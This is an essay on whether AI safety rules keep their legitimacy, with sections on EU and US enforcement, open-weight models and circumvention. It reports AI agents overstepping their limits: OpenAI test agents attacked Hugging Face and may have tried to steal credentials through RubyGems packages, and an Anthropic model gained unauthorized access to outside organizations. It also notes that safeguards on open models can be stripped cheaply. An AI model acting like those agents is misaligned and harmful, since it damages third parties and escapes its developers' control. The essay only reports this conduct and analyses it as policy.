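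The Commission confirmed that it had received no formal report on RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv also found that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, cites a Commission statement to Reuters that OpenAI had reported it.

OpenAI may not have broken the law in any of these cases. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", which it defines as those leading to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI's lawyers think "property" probably means physical objects, which would exclude most hacking. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind companies or courts.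 The Act may also not cover models that a company never puts on the European market, and OpenAI said it did not intend to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Under a strict reading, it isn't clear that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but it did. That looks like willing cooperation, although Hugging Face is large enough that it probably would have traced the attack anyway, so staying silent was risky. The public did not learn of the RubyGems incident for four months, until independent researchers described it in September. LawAI says some of the packages were attempts to steal users' credentials. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm they had tried to exploit security flaws.

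The vague definition of "serious" leaves room for legal avoidance, so a developer could have behaved this way either because it had honest doubts about the law or because it resented the regulator.

### Investigations but no fines

The AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Cornelißen reports that most went to firms not already in informal contact with the office. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for developers to get their house in order, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases.

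By October the AI Office was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as summarized by Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Lawyers told reporters that the Act does not cover testing because it exempts research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies and that formal investigations could open that month.

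American states moved faster but mostly used older laws. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers from OpenAI about the hack (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Alabama followed with a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California served another at the end of September and said it was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

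California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, accuses the company of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about its safety practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

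No regulator had announced a fine under SB 53 or the EU's rules for general-purpose models by early December, and New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. These laws are too new for the absence of fines to mean much, since complex investigations of large companies often take years.

The EU can impose much larger fines than California. For a company with annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum of 3 percent comes to $600 million, while California can seek at most $1 million per violation of SB 53. In its lawsuit, California is asking for only $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, the penalties would total $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could cost the company far more.

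### Washington's voluntary program

Federal officials spent much of the same year arguing with the states over who should make the rules. In December 2025, President Trump signed an order to preempt or penalize burdensome state AI laws. The administration objected that a "patchwork" of state rules could slow American companies in a race with foreign competitors. Lawyers at the law firm DWT (2025) expected states to challenge any steps to carry out the order. Just before SB 53 took effect, developers in California therefore saw the federal government treating some state laws as obstacles to remove.

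The 2 June 2026 order that set up the voluntary testing framework came after a postponed signing ceremony and visible disagreement within the administration, according to Duque's *What the new AI cybersecurity order signals for content licensing* (2026). The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, saw the order as the administration's attempt to deal with serious national security risks while still opposing regulation.

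Ten days later the Commerce Department, citing national security, issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend access to two of its most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for users in Europe and elsewhere, as China Daily (2026) reported. The Brennan Center calls the order a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5. The department relied on export controls, which limit what Americans may supply to people abroad, and access returned on 1 July, according to Conner.

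OpenAI came under pressure next. On 26 June it confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organizations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI released one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July.

The government had reason to worry, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help foreign intelligence services as well as the people who defend against them. Congress could not have passed a new law in the time it takes to release a model, but export controls already existed. The attack on Hugging Face soon showed that advanced models could break into other companies even when nobody had told them to.

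But the same attack exposed a weakness in controlling releases. According to LawAI, GPT-5.6 Sol agents took part in the attack, which began before the model's public release. The danger arose during OpenAI's own tests. A government that focuses on who may use a finished model can miss what happens while the developer is still testing it.

Critics objected to the policy for different reasons. Stratfor, which analyzes geopolitics for businesses, thought it threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win customers abroad. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* called the framework "voluntary" in name only. The paper and Conner largely agree about what the government is doing in practice, and both could object to how officials introduced government testing without opposing the testing itself.

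The administration's refusal to release the framework strengthens their case. Officials could reasonably keep some of it secret, such as how the National Security Agency measures hacking ability, since those details might help attackers. It is harder to see why they should withhold how long a review can take or whether a developer can appeal.

The program also fits poorly with Weber's idea of legal authority. Testing was supposed to be voluntary under the published order, but within a month the government had caused one developer to withdraw its best models and another to restrict a launch. Companies may well obey such demands, but they cannot easily tell which rule the demands are based on.

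### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic asked the Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Two courts have ruled on the dispute, with opposite results. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, which the government had made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the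 case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

The government's concern is understandable, since an army does not want a supplier that could change or limit a tool in the middle of an operation, whatever the supplier's motives. But if the California court is right, officials used a security power to punish a company for its views, which is hard to reconcile with the neutrality that Tyler considers essential to procedural justice. Other developers may conclude that publicly limiting how governments use their models is dangerous, even though safety advocates want companies to promise such limits.

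The dispute also shows that companies can still challenge the government in court. Anthropic won in one court, lost in another, and kept litigating after the loss. This fits Easton's distinction, since a company can think badly of the current administration and still accept the system that lets it sue.

### A lawsuit over slowing down

In September 2026, the leaders of several large developers, including OpenAI, agreed to strengthen their safety efforts after Anthropic's chief executive called for coordination to improve safety standards, according to Euractiv. Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal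 agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

Agreements between AI companies to delay a product for safety raise a real problem in competition law. Such agreements can hurt customers, just as agreements to raise prices can, and companies could use safety as an excuse. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's, Sam Altman, said safety work did not need to wait for one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators.

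The suit bears on Levi's condition that others must comply too. A developer that would accept a month's delay if its rivals did the same may risk a lawsuit if it gets them to agree. Only a government can safely assure it that they will also delay, by making the delay compulsory for all of them. The suit has little to do with lost legitimacy, because private customers brought it and no court has decided it.

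### What has made companies comply

Legal force seems to have produced much information that voluntary disclosure did not. According to California's complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The complaint gives one side of a legal dispute, and OpenAI may have thought many of the other incidents too minor to publish. In Europe, the AI Office also had to follow up voluntary answers with formal requests, and it can fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers.

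The effect of penalty size is harder to judge. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack in Europe, where fines can be very large, while California's law did not require a report. The fines could explain this contrast, but so could the narrower scope of California's law. If fear of fines were decisive, one might expect OpenAI to have reported RubyGems too, as a precaution. Its silence suggests that it thought a fine was unlikely or was confident in its reading of the law.

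Concern for its reputation probably explains part of OpenAI's behavior after July. The company published technical reports on the hack, and in September it disclosed more cases of agents misbehaving and announced an internal system for reporting incidents faster. By then, independent researchers had exposed the RubyGems incident, 15 states had demanded answers, and current and former employees of AI companies had spoken publicly about the risks. OpenAI may have been protecting its social license, like the large chemical companies that Gunningham and his coauthors studied. But the public learned of many of these incidents only because somebody looked for them.

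Companies also have strong commercial reasons to stay on good terms with governments, which buy their products and can block their sales. OpenAI agreed to limit its GPT-5.6 launch two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to act, so it had reason to cooperate whether or not it respected the testing framework. Anthropic's motive for offering the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model is less clear. Pisonero Hernández reported the offer before the AI Office's powers became binding in August. Anthropic may have accepted that European officials had a right to examine the model, or it may have wanted their goodwill before they could demand access.

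There is little direct evidence that developers comply because they accept a regulator's authority. Clear evidence would be a company obeying a burdensome rule that it could have broken unnoticed and without losing anything, and none of these cases fits that description. There is not much evidence that developers reject regulators' authority outright, either. xAI fiercely attacked a particular law, but it did so in court. In December 2025 it sued to block a California law that requires companies to reveal their training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

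Perhaps the most informative example came in June, when Anthropic suspended its two best models on the Commerce Department's orders, in the same year that it was accusing the government of punishing its speech. A company that doubts an authority's fairness may therefore still obey when officials can check its compliance and punish violations severely, as Kirchler and colleagues' framework predicts for a powerful authority. The example does not show that the same company would volunteer an embarrassing test result that officials could not discover themselves.

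### Legitimacy lost through official conduct

Tyler's account suggests that governments could lose legitimacy with developers by treating them unfairly, even in a booming economy. The federal program falls short of his standard for giving reasons because its terms are secret, and a court has found that officials retaliated against one of the companies they oversee. In 2026, such conduct has given people working at frontier developers more reason to doubt the government's fairness than unemployment has.

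European officials have given less cause for complaint about neutrality, but they have not always met their own obligations under the EU AI Act. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for enforcing the Act, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Companies asked to report incidents "without undue delay" may notice that governments have missed their own deadline. Civil society groups have urged EU leaders to support full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*), which suggests that these groups do not take it for granted.

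When staff move between companies and regulators, people could also lose confidence in the regulators' neutrality. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on how to carry out SB 53, which lets developers design their own safeguards while public bodies verify their claims. Since working on the report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Some movement is unavoidable because few people understand frontier models well enough to regulate them. But it may still look to a rival company or a displaced worker as if the industry and its regulators are the same small group of people.

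Nobody has measured whether any of this has changed what developers believe about a regulator's right to give them orders. Their executives praise cooperation in public and sue when it serves their interests, but neither shows whether they accept that right. The engineers who know what internal tests found may think differently from the executives, and nobody has surveyed them either.

The same conduct may also affect the public and the companies in opposite ways. Voters who think the Trump administration takes AI's risks too lightly might welcome an order that forces a company to withdraw a model, even if the company's lawyers consider the procedure arbitrary. After the Hugging Face attack, Republican attorneys general in Iowa and Alabama and a Democratic attorney general in California pursued OpenAI. Shared concern about a company that had lost control of its models seems to have mattered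 more to them than federal objections to state regulation.

Job losses and official conduct may both help explain declining legitimacy, because job losses could affect how officials treat AI companies. A government facing millions of unemployed voters might punish an unpopular AI company without much regard for procedure, or quietly excuse a company that promised to build a factory or a data center. Either would give other developers reason to doubt that the rules applied equally, and under Levi's theory that doubt alone could make some of them less willing to comply.

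## Open-weight models and other ways around AI rules

Much of a government's power over frontier developers depends on the developers running their models as a service. When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, the company could suspend two models because every request to them went through computers it controlled. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot suspend copies that people have already downloaded. Those people can run the weights on their own or rented machines, alter them and share them, and neither the publisher nor a regulator knows how many copies exist.

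A company that hosts its model can refuse dangerous requests, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and fix a flaw for all users at once. With open weights, whoever runs a copy decides whether to do any of this. The European Commission says it could recall a model in an extreme case, but a recall would stop new downloads only from sites that complied and would not affect copies people already had.

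Holding back a dangerous model may only briefly delay others from getting the same capabilities. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, a Chinese company, could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release.

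### What the law asks of publishers

The EU's AI Act exempts ordinary open models from some requirements. Their publishers need not write the technical documentation that other providers must give regulators and business customers, though they must still have a copyright policy and summarize their training data. To qualify, they must use a free and open license, make the model's parameters and architecture public, and not charge for it, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. A license that allows only research use, or that requires large businesses to get separate permission, does not count as open (Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* gives both examples).

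The leniency does not extend to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that publishers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the weights are open.

People who modify a published model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, someone who changes a model becomes its provider mainly if the change takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. If the original took $60 million worth of computing, a modifier would have to spend over $20 million to inherit the publisher's duties. The change regulators should worry about most is the removal of safeguards, which the House committee says would cost a few thousand dollars for Zhipu's model, thousands of times too little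 to trigger the rule.

California's SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It counts a model as deployed once its developer lets others use, modify or copy it, which covers publishing the weights. Before deploying a model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report describing the model and its intended uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The duty to report critical incidents is harder to apply, because the developer may never hear about an incident involving someone else's copy.

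Both laws are also hard to enforce against publishers abroad. California could seek a penalty from a Chinese company whose model passed the 10²⁶ threshold, but it would struggle to collect if the company had no staff or property in the United States. Such a company answers mainly to its own government, so what Americans or Europeans think of their regulators has little effect on what it publishes.

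### Avoidance and evasion

A business that finds the rules for one model inconvenient can often switch to another model that those rules barely cover. This is avoidance, which is lawful, whereas evasion means breaking a rule that applies, such as when a developer hides an incident it had to report.

Legitimacy affects evasion more directly than avoidance. People who think an authority has the right to make a rule have a reason not to break it, but they can avoid it by choosing a less regulated product without feeling they have done wrong. A rise in avoidance is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped accepting the authority.

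Many rules for online services bind the company but not its customers, so a customer who gets around a block may defeat the law's purpose without breaking any law. Most of the people in the best-measured cases, which come from Italy, Britain and the United States, were in this position.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

At the start of April 2023, Italy's data protection authority stopped OpenAI from offering ChatGPT in the country, citing privacy law. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after responding to the authority's concerns.

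Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the activity of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with that of programmers in Austria and France. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50 percent in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT. That figure covers only releases of finished software by users who listed an employer or other organization. Other measures of output showed no clear change.

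Their 2024 paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, replaced the first and dropped the claim. With over 36,000 programmers and Spain added to the comparison, they found no significant overall effect on output. Less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, perhaps because they no longer had to deal with its mistakes. However, Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and tasks listed for their projects. One analysis in another study, *Beyond Code* (2025), estimated that the ban lowered productivity by 8.7 percent, so the economic cost remains uncertain.

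The evidence that Italians looked for a way around the ban is more consistent. Kreitmeir and Raschky examined searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), services that can make a user appear to be in another country, in both of their papers. On the first working day of the ban, these searches were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than would be expected from searches in other EU countries. The increase faded over the next three days. Use of one part of Tor, an anonymity network, rose by about 9 percent that week.

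People can search for a VPN without using one, and interest may have faded because they had found what they needed or because they gave up. Many employers also prohibit VPNs on work devices. Rival chatbots stayed available throughout the ban, so an Italian programmer could avoid it by switching to one.

Nobody asked these users what they thought of the authority, and they may have considered it entirely legitimate but wanted to use ChatGPT again. The order was aimed at OpenAI, which complied within a day or so, cutting off everyone who did not try to get around the block. If ChatGPT's weights had been public, OpenAI's compliance would have affected only its own website.

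### Age checks in Britain and the United States

In July 2025 British law began requiring adult websites, and other services that carry content harmful to children, to check users' ages. Ofcom, the regulator, estimates in its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) that daily users of VPN apps in the UK rose from 1.2 million to 2.2 million and stayed at the higher level. An earlier estimate based on another supplier's data had shown the increase fading. The data do not show why people used VPNs or how many of them were children.

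Far more people went through the checks than avoided them with a VPN. A sample of 32 services completed over 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025. Daily visits to some 21,000 adult sites fell by about a third, although part of the fall may be people whose VPNs hid them from the count. Some people moved to sites that ignored the law. Ofcom tracked 17 sites without checks, and 10 gained visitors. It concludes that age checks work on individual sites but not yet across the whole sector.

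The British evidence also shows that people can want a rule without trusting those who carry it out. In one of Ofcom's studies, almost all participants supported stricter age checks in principle, but many worried about the security of their data. In a survey of people who used adult sites, 96 percent of those who had ways of bypassing the checks named a concern about personal data. That figure may be too high, because privacy is a more respectable answer than impatience. Still, it suggests that people can refuse to comply because they distrust the company doing the checks, even when they don't dispute Parliament's right to require them.

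BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026) reports a government-commissioned survey of 2,299 people aged 11 to 17. Just over half said they had deliberately chosen a website, app or game to avoid an age check, and 39 percent said they had got around a check directly, mostly simple ones that rely on the user's word. When those who had succeeded were asked what would put them off, their most common answers were checks that were harder to beat (44 percent), a permanent ban from the service (40 percent) and a message to their parents (39 percent).

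American states are a tougher test because sites there have been less willing to comply. Twenty-five states have passed age-check laws since 2023, and several prominent sites responded by blocking everyone in those states. *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?* (Brown, Davis and Pope, 2026) tracked individual users' browsing to find out where they went.

| What happened to every 100 hours spent on top adult sites | Hours |
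|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 10 |
| Stopped | 10 |

The laws reduced time on these sites by only about a tenth. The largest gap in enforcement was sites that did not comply, which users could visit without any special skill. On sites that did restrict access, users kept up three fifths of their earlier viewing by using VPNs. The NYU study *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* found a similar pattern in web searches, with searches for a major noncompliant site rising by 48 percent and searches for VPNs by 24 percent.

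Enforcement against adult sites themselves seems to help. Ofcom has opened investigations covering 88 adult services, and 73 percent of them have since added age checks or blocked British users. It has also fined seven companies a total of about £4.4 million. But adult sites must stay easy to find to keep their audience, so regulators can find them too. An AI model on someone's own computer doesn't need an audience, and a regulator has nothing to investigate until the model causes harm.

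### American companies and Chinese models

Many American businesses already openly use models beyond the reach of American regulators. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China spent seven months examining Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). One Airbnb assistant built on Alibaba's Qwen models handles about 80,000 conversations a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

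This is at most avoidance, because American law does not prohibit companies from using these models, as Slashdot noted in July, though some government departments have banned them for their own staff. The companies' motives appear to have little to do with safety rules. In a letter published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the two Republican chairs acknowledged that businesses may choose Chinese models because they are capable, cheap and easy to customize. Nothing in the investigation suggests that Airbnb used them to protest against California's legislature.

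The chairs compare the trend to the spread of equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Small American phone carriers kept buying it after official warnings because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to trace than radio equipment, since a business can adapt a model, rename it and build it into products without disclosing its origin. They also argue that Chinese models can behave differently in ways that ordinary tests may miss.

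The comparison has weaknesses. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, so the developer does not automatically receive Airbnb's customer data and cannot switch the models off from China. A company can also test a downloaded model for as long as it likes, which it cannot do with a hosted service that changes every few weeks. Three examples, which the committees call illustrative, are too few to show how common the practice is or how much risk it adds. The chairs have an evident interest in promoting American technology as well as in security.

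Even so, the case matters for AI safety rules because it shows how readily businesses will change models to save money. If rules made American models noticeably more expensive or less useful, some customers would switch to models whose publishers had done less testing. The temptation would be stronger in an economic slump, when a company struggling to pay its staff might pick the cheapest model available, whatever it thought of the government. Observers could then mistake budget cuts for declining respect for the rules.

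### What persuaded people to stop pirating

Music and film companies have spent more than 25 years dealing with files that anyone can copy and that can't be recalled. Economists have studied three possible remedies: punishing or blocking piracy, persuading people that copyright is fair, and selling a legal product that people prefer to pirated copies.

In December 2007 the television network NBC withdrew its shows from Apple's iTunes store, creating a natural experiment on legal supply. In *Converting Pirates Without Cannibalizing Purchasers* (2010), Brett Danaher, Michael Smith and colleagues compared piracy of NBC's shows with piracy of other networks' shows. Piracy of the NBC shows rose by 11.4 percent, an increase about twice as large as the shows' previous iTunes sales. When the shows returned to the store nine months later, piracy fell by a smaller amount, which could have been due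 to chance. Some people who had learned to pirate did not go back to paying, so regulators considering a temporary ban risk evasion that continues after the ban ends.

Enforcement has had mixed results. In 2012, British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, then the dominant piracy site. Danaher, Smith and colleagues found in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (2020) that its users moved to other piracy sites or VPNs and did not increase their use of legal services. When the courts blocked 53 sites in 2014, affected users increased their use of legal subscription services by 7 to 12 percent. Blocking seems to work when it makes piracy in general inconvenient and users have a legal alternative.

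Under a 2009 French law, people who repeatedly pirated material online received warnings and could eventually lose their internet connection. Danaher and colleagues estimated that iTunes song sales rose by over 22 percent compared with similar countries, with the largest increases in heavily pirated genres such as rap. But Michael Arnold and colleagues found no sign that the law had deterred piracy in a survey of about 2,000 French internet users. The warnings may have led casual downloaders to buy music while regular pirates found other channels for piracy.

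The evidence on fairness is the thinnest. In *Copyright Backlash* (2011), Ben Depoorter and colleagues reported experiments in which penalties that people considered excessive increased their opposition to copyright law, particularly among frequent downloaders. The results support Tyler's emphasis on fair treatment, but they concern attitudes more than behavior. An example from the same period points the other way. In October 2007, the band Radiohead let fans download an album at any price they chose, including nothing. It is hard to imagine fairer terms, yet people downloaded the album from file-sharing networks about 2.3 million times in under a month, evidently out of habit or convenience.

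These studies suggest that a good legal alternative changed behavior the most, and that broad enforcement helped by making the illegal option less convenient. Perceived fairness may have mattered too, but no one has shown that it has a comparably large effect outside the laboratory.

American politicians are trying something similar with AI. The House report's first recommendation is to build an American alternative to Chinese models, and Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This could work for Airbnb, which wants a cheap and capable assistant. It would not work for someone who wants help with a biological weapon, because no legal service can offer that help the way a licensed service can offer a film pirate the same film.

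### Whom legitimacy can influence

A regulator's legitimacy probably matters most to the companies that host open models. Anyone may be able to copy the weights, but most people get them from a few well-known sites. The largest models also need more computing power than an ordinary laptop has, so businesses usually rent it. Hosts have reputations, lawyers and investors. A host that accepted the regulator's authority might remove a dangerous model on request, without waiting for a court order, and report customers who seemed to be preparing an attack.

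Ordinary businesses and users can be persuaded to comply in a similar way, though default settings and convenience often matter as much as belief. A programmer who thinks a safety rule is reasonable may leave a model's safeguards in place even if nobody would notice their removal. Since a regulator can catch only so many violators, such restraint would help keep violations from multiplying.

Greater legitimacy would not stop a few people who are determined to do harm. Suppose a million people can run a model, 50,000 of them would casually ignore the rules for it, and ten want to use it for a catastrophic attack. If greater legitimacy persuades 40,000 of the casual violators to comply, harms that add up person by person, such as spam and petty fraud, might fall by 80 percent, but the ten would be unaffected. If each of them has a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds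 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, both before and after the change. These numbers are invented, and 5 percent is surely too high for most catastrophes, but the same reasoning holds for smaller chances.

In a less extreme example, intruders broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports cited by the House committee, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Whoever did it was already willing to commit a serious crime, so a better opinion of AI regulators would have made little difference.

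Legitimacy could still reduce the danger indirectly, by making a would-be attacker's colleagues, relatives or server company more willing to tell the authorities if they notice something suspicious. If five of the ten plotters in the example were caught this way, the chance of at least one success would fall from 40 to 23 percent. That is a substantial reduction, but most governments would still find the remaining risk intolerable. For the gravest harms, then, the decision to publish a model's weights matters more than how willingly the public obeys the rules afterwards, unless governments can supervise the chips and data centers that the largest models need.

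### Does open release make AI more legitimate?

Supporters of open models argue that openness is itself a remedy for distrust. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that open models would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies. If people lose their jobs to AI while a handful of firms collect the profits, they have good reason to resent those firms and any government that protects them. A laid-off translator who can run a capable model herself at least has a share in the technology. Outside researchers can also examine an open model directly, which partly answers Abiri's complaint that people cannot accept an authority whose reasoning is hidden from them.

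If a government banned open-weight models in the name of safety, the main beneficiaries would be the companies that sell access to closed ones, and critics would say those companies had written the rules. Small business owners who depended on open models might then feel justified in evading the ban.

Elizabeth Seger and colleagues gave the main reply in *Democratising AI* (2023), pointing out that access to a technology is different from a say in how society governs it. When a company publishes a model's weights, it makes an irreversible decision for everybody without consulting them, including the people who use the model and those who never will but could be harmed by its misuse.

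Open release does not always spread power. The House committee describes China's support for open models as a strategy for making other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and notes that some new licenses already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The committee may exaggerate how well this strategy can work, because a business can keep using the version it downloaded under the old terms. It would lose only the improvements, but AI advances so quickly that an old model soon becomes a poor substitute.

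The claim that openness builds legitimacy for AI rules is plausible but unproven. Researchers could test it by telling randomly assigned groups that a model is open or closed and asking who should have the right to regulate it. The claim is most convincing for models that can do only limited damage. Releasing a model that can build cyberattacks also gives power to people who would use it against others, and a government that could not protect the victims would lose legitimacy.

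## Governance designs that could keep rules legitimate under strain

A government that expects AI to put many people out of work can try to preserve their belief in its authority, or it can write safety rules that depend less on that belief. Fair procedures, public participation and compensation mainly help preserve the belief, while supervising a few chip suppliers and data centers mostly reduces the need for it. Nobody has tested any of these designs on AI rules during a slump, so the evidence comes from university laboratories, Indonesian villages, trade policy and the American market for illegal drugs.

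### Fair procedure

Abiri proposes three principles for making power over AI acceptable to the people who live under it. He meant them mainly for AI systems that govern people, but they suit agencies that regulate AI companies equally well.

- Integration means that rules come from bodies people already accept as lawmakers, such as a legislature or an agency acting under a statute. Those bodies give reasons, revise the rules on a schedule and have a duty to answer petitions for change.
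- Familiarity means that people can find and follow the rules. A regulator would keep one public register, write in plain language, log every change and give notice before a major one.
- Contestation means that anyone a decision harms can get an impartial second look by a published deadline, and a remedy if the decision was wrong.

Under these principles, Congress would put the federal testing program in a statute, with published time limits for reviews. A company that had to withdraw a model could appeal to judges with security clearance and expect a ruling within, say, two weeks.

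Some of these measures would probably raise legitimacy even if the rules stayed the same. Abiri cites an experiment in China in which proper legal form made policies seem more legitimate, including censorship of online speech. Signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. The censorship result suggests that good form can also win acceptance for bad rules. The police trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge shows that officials can behave more fairly without residents seeing them as more legitimate.

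Regulators may worry that appeals favor whoever has the most lawyers, since a frontier developer could keep a dangerous model on sale for months while it argued about procedure. Legislators can prevent this by letting emergency orders take effect before any appeal is heard. A developer that wins its appeal will still have lost a few weeks' sales, but that loss is tolerable because it lets regulators stop a dangerous release.

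A harder problem is that procedures can exist mainly for show. Abiri warns that organizations can win deference with policies and review boards that change little in practice, and that reviewers can do little about this if they depend on the organization for their powers and information. A public register of appeals would help outsiders notice when this happens. If the register showed that a regulator had heard 50 appeals and reversed none of its decisions, the regulator might have been right every time, but companies would have reason to doubt that.

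### Letting people vote on the rules

People may obey a rule more readily if they helped to choose it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested this with 276 students at Brown University, who played a game in groups of four for real money. In each round, two players separately chose to cooperate or defect. A player's score depended on both choices:

| Player's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
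|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, without a fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with a fine | 48 | 40 |

After ten rounds, each group voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. Without the fine, a player always earned more by defecting. The computer then either applied the result of the vote or chose at random whether to impose the fine, and the players learned which method it had used.

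The fine is too mild to guarantee cooperation. If p is the chance that the other player cooperates, cooperating pays better only when

50p + 10(1 − p) > 48p + 40(1 − p)

which means that p must exceed 30/32, or about 94 percent. A player who cares only about points will therefore cooperate only if she is nearly certain that the other player will too, much like the taxpayers in Levi's theory who pay on condition that others pay.

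The table below gives the share who cooperated under the fine in the first round after the vote.

| | The vote decided | The computer decided |
|---|---|---|
| Players who had voted for the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Players who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |

Dal Bó and colleagues compared people who voted the same way, because groups that choose a fine contain more people who would cooperate anyway. They found that the fine raised cooperation by about 50 percentage points when the group had chosen it and 36 points when the computer had, so the vote made the fine about 40 percent more effective.

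But the vote made no immediate difference to players who had opposed the fine. They cooperated more for a few later rounds, partly because they kept meeting supporters who cooperated, and then the effect faded. A developer that lobbied against a safety law is in the same position as these players. Majority support for the law may do little to make that developer obey it, though it could encourage the developer's employees and business customers.

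*Is There a Dividend of Democracy?* (Markussen and Tyran, 2023), a later review of dozens of such experiments, concluded that the benefit of voting is too inconsistent to count as an established fact. In one study it describes, voting made supporters of a sanction more cooperative and made the outvoted minority less cooperative by about as much. Another found a much stronger effect in groups of two or four than in groups of ten.

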